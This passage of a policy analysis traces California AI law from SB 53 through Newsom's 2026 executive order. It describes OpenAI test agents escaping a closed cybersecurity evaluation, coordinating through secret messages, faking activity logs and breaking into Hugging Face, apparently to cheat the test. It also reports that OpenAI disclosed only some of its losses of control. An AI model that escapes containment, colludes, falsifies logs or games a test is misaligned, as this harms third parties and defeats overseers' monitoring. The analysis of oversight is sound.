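Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a much smaller bill than SB 1047, covering whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the report came out, he added transparency requirements for the largest AI companies. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, dated 9 July 2025, he described them as an application of the report's "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

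Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The newer Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The California State Assembly analysis lists civil society, labour and AI safety groups among the supporters, along with Anthropic. The Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, also backed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. OpenAI opposed it.

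SB 53 kept the most widely accepted part of SB 1047, the duty to publish a safety plan, as well as incident reports, some protection for whistleblowers and CalCompute. But it has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement, and Wiener stressed in his summary on the California State Senate website that it imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe more narrowly in money terms, as more than $1 billion in damage, twice the figure in SB 1047. But it specifies a number of casualties (50 or more), which SB 1047 did not.

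The result is very close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| | SB 1047, final text | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides what is in it | Developer, subject to a duty of reasonable care | Developer | Developer, on topics the law lists |
| Large fines before any harm | Only for an imminent risk | For having no plan, breaking it or lying about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million for breaking the law |
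| Liability after a catastrophe | Penalties and damages | Shared liability if a poor plan contributed | None added |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on fines. It lets the state fine a company that publishes no plan or misleads the public about its plan, even if nobody is in danger. Anthropic had asked for this in 2024, but Wiener's final text of SB 1047 left it out.

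SB 53 differs from Anthropic's proposal mainly on liability. Anthropic had wanted the state to let companies decide what their safety plans contained, because a company with a poor plan would be liable after a catastrophe. SB 53 lets companies decide but doesn't add that liability. A company could therefore publish a weak plan, follow it faithfully and owe nothing under SB 53, though victims could still sue for negligence.

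Wiener made further concessions late in the session. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the amendments:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm;
- exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with good reason;
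- blocked local governments from passing their own rules on frontier models;
- let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public and send the state confidential summaries.

The exemption for honest mistakes was sensible and would have answered the investors' best objection to the perjury clause in SB 1047. The whistleblower change was harder to defend. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The changes to the provisions on incidents and internal models mattered within a year.

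### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar bill, Assembly Member Alex Bores's RAISE Act. Before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign it, the San Francisco Public Press judged that the bill had withstood the companies' lobbying better than SB 53. New York's legislators had largely preserved stiff fines, demanded more transparency and covered models derived from the largest ones, but they too had made late compromises.

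Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Like SB 1047, it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. In 2026 Illinois brought back compulsory audits in its own law, SB 315.

Some of what Wiener gave up has become law in other states. This supports the advocates' view that legislatures were willing to go further than Newsom, and partly supports the opponents' warning that states would end up with different rules.

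### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside a closed environment. They found a way onto the internet, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, apparently all to cheat on the test.

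Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

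OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California officials decided that the company had no duty to report it to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

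GovAI, a research organisation, pointed out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. It added that even the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

The public learned most of the details from an investigation that OpenAI allowed the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to conduct on OpenAI's terms. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

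Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. He believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, said the bill would have let the state start working on mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent such losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

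Not all of the bill's opponents had changed their minds. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Most of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom for a veto declined to comment or did not reply. Two years after they had asked California to wait for Congress, there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the incident?

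SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

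The agents' escape was plainly a loss of control, but it injured nobody. Wiener's summary of the bill had listed "loss of model control" and "major cyber-attacks" as examples of reportable incidents. The escape did not count as one, most likely because a late amendment required actual harm.

The fourth category is less clear than the state suggested in its answer. The agents faked their logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive monitors. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and this one was designed to test hacking skills. California could have argued that the incident was reportable under this category, though it would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

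An incident could fall under SB 1047 without anyone being hurt. Two of the bill's four kinds of incident fit the attack well: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls. The attack would also have had to increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state could have argued that it did, because agents able to escape, coordinate and break into another company might do the same to a power grid. OpenAI could have replied that the attack revealed a risk without adding to it, and that its target was a set of test answers.

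The bill would also have applied only if the agents ran on a covered model or a derivative of one. OpenAI does not publish the cost of its models or the number of operations it uses to train them. SB 53 covers more in this respect because it has no cost condition for the model.

Wiener is therefore probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the attack, and the company would have had 72 hours to do so. If the irregular activity in May counted as a reportable incident, the state might have known about the problem weeks before the attack. Incident reports did not have to be published, so the public might still not have known.

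It is much harder to say that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to a model the developer was only evaluating. The duties at that stage were to protect the model against theft and misuse, to be able to shut it down and to follow the safety protocol. OpenAI would also have needed an outside auditor in 2026, but the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 2027. Even a good auditor might have missed the problem or found it too late.

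### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two older laws. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a whole community shares. Bonta alleges in the complaint that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but made only 27 of these cases public.

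OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published.

The suit shows that California had some power to act without SB 1047. Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, much as he could have under the vetoed bill. But he has to persuade a judge that old, general laws apply to a new situation, and he can seek a civil penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

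Under SB 1047, a breach that led to property damage or theft could have brought a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or more than $10 million for any covered model. Bonta would have to prove 2,000 violations by both defendants to reach $10 million, though he is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

### Newsom's order of September 2026

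OpenAI changed its position before Newsom did. In August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 18 September Newsom signed an order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It opens much as his veto message did, with praise for California's lead in AI, but it then asks for advice on four changes to the law:

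- placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which auditors would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The audits, the shutdown requirement and the broader definition of incidents all have counterparts in SB 1047, and auditors working inside the laboratories would go further than its yearly audits. But the order only called for recommendations on these subjects. It required nothing of the companies and did not mention liability.

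The order also set deadlines for two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying organisations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The framework must be ready for applications by May 2027, and the state must finish setting up the registry by December 2027.

Newsom's office published the recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) gives more details. On most points, the recommendations are stricter than SB 1047.

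| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | Not required | During training, development and deployment |
| Safety standards | Developer's own, with state guidance to consider | Developer's own | Set by the state |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required | Developer must show it can, and the state may order it in an emergency |
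| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers beyond current employees | Contractors and advisers | No | Contractors and former employees |
| AI that designs its own successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | State may limit it |
| New liability for catastrophes | Yes | No | Not listed |

The recommendations also address auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them, a weakness that SB 1047 shared. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke their licences.

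Four experts, none from the 2024 group, advised on the report. One of them, Stanford professor Rob Reich, said a frontier developer's cafeteria faced more oversight than its models. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had made nearly the same comparison when they asked Newsom to support SB 1047.

### Which lessons have held up

The advocates were right that the legislature was on their side. It went on to pass SB 53 and then the two laws on auditors. They were also right about the public, but Newsom didn't act as if voters cared until there was a real incident. He had announced the veto on a Sunday, whereas he promoted the 2026 recommendations on a visit to Washington, shortly before a presidential campaign many people expect him to run.

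The belief that concessions do not win over opponents is partly right. OpenAI opposed SB 53 even though Wiener had removed liability, audits and the shutdown requirement, and it changed its position only after its own agents had attacked someone. But Newsom, whose agreement Wiener needed, signed the milder bill, and Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, openly supported SB 53. Nobody can tell which concessions were necessary, but one of the late ones, a narrower definition of an incident, probably kept the Hugging Face attack out of the law.

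Later events give less support to Alexander's emphasis on personal connections. Newsom still had the same donors and friends in 2025 and 2026, but he signed one frontier AI law and then proposed a tougher one. A working group, a less demanding bill and a series of alarming incidents explain this better than any change in his connections. Those connections may still have decided the outcome in 2024, when the arguments were more evenly matched and nothing had yet gone badly wrong.

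The movement has since gained connections of its own. Wiener won election to Congress in November 2026, and Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, asked how much influence he could have there as a freshman. Mission Local reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support his campaign. Tino Cuéllar, whom Newsom appointed as an adviser on the day of the veto, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His case shows that ties between the state and the industry can help a company that favours regulation as well as those that resist it.

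Ball's advice to split the bill has fared best. Wiener started again with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, added transparency requirements when the advisers' report supported them, and left audits to other bills. All three pieces Ball named have since become law in some form, though California does not yet require any developer to hire an auditor. Splitting the bill took longer than passing SB 1047 would have, and the liability provisions, which Ball did not name, have not been reintroduced.

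Wiblin's popular front has not had a real test. Unions and progressive groups supported SB 53, so the alliance Ball feared continued, but they did not turn the bill into an omnibus. Separate California laws covered children, workers and people living near data centres, many of which Newsom signed in September 2026. AI safety groups have so far worked with the left without adopting its whole programme.

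The warnings about harsher regulation were wrong about SB 53 but look more accurate now. MultiState noted that SB 53 regulates the developers of AI models rather than the businesses that deploy them, so Newsom did not take the approach Mowshowitz feared, at least for catastrophic risks. The law was also less strict than SB 1047. The 2026 recommendations are much stricter, but anti-technology socialists had little to do with them. A governor who had been friendly to the industry commissioned them after AI agents attacked other companies.

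### Did the veto lead to a better law?

Some critics of SB 1047 predicted that the veto would lead to better policy, and Newsom's office still defends it on those grounds. Tara Gallegos, his spokesperson, told Mission Local that questions about the veto left out SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

This view has some merit. SB 53 rests on a report by experts from both sides of the earlier debate, and a leading developer supported it. The law can penalise a company for lying even if nobody has been hurt. It also uses a company's revenue instead of a model's cost, which avoids the $100 million condition that would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. Wiener himself said in February 2026 that the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive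 Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

But SB 53, which Newsom signed, does not fix his main complaint about SB 1047, that it left out models from smaller companies. The new law puts those models off until later. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, includes a finding that they may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

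The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the substance of SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wanted a federal law to require developers to take safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, which is close to the central duty in SB 1047. It also doubted that Congress would keep a law like SB 53 up to date. California relies on an agency to recommend new definitions every year and on its legislature to adopt them, and Congress passes far fewer bills than that legislature does.

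The strongest argument against the veto is the delay. SB 1047 would have taken effect at the start of 2025, a year before SB 53, and its audits would have begun in 2026. California will not be ready to accept applications from independent auditors until 2027, and it still has to pass a law that makes companies use them. Bores told Mission Local that governments should plan their response before an attack, as they do in national security. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack was far from a major catastrophe, so he can still claim to have acted in time. But he acted after the attack had served as a warning, and SB 1047's supporters had wanted to be ready for it.

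However, if SB 1047 had been signed, it might have spent those two years in court, since its main targets had fought it to the end, and an early ruling against it could have discouraged other states. The industry might also have adapted quickly, as it did to SB 53. The 2026 recommendations could still produce a stronger law than SB 1047, which would make the veto look like a damaging delay rather than a defeat.

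Safety groups are pressing for that law now. Nearly everyone quoted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) praised the plan, as one would expect in a collection of reactions that Newsom's office published. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier models, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, and that Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project asked him and the legislature to act at once.

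Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Lost Coast Outpost reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised early legislation on incident reporting and on a state power to shut models down. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.
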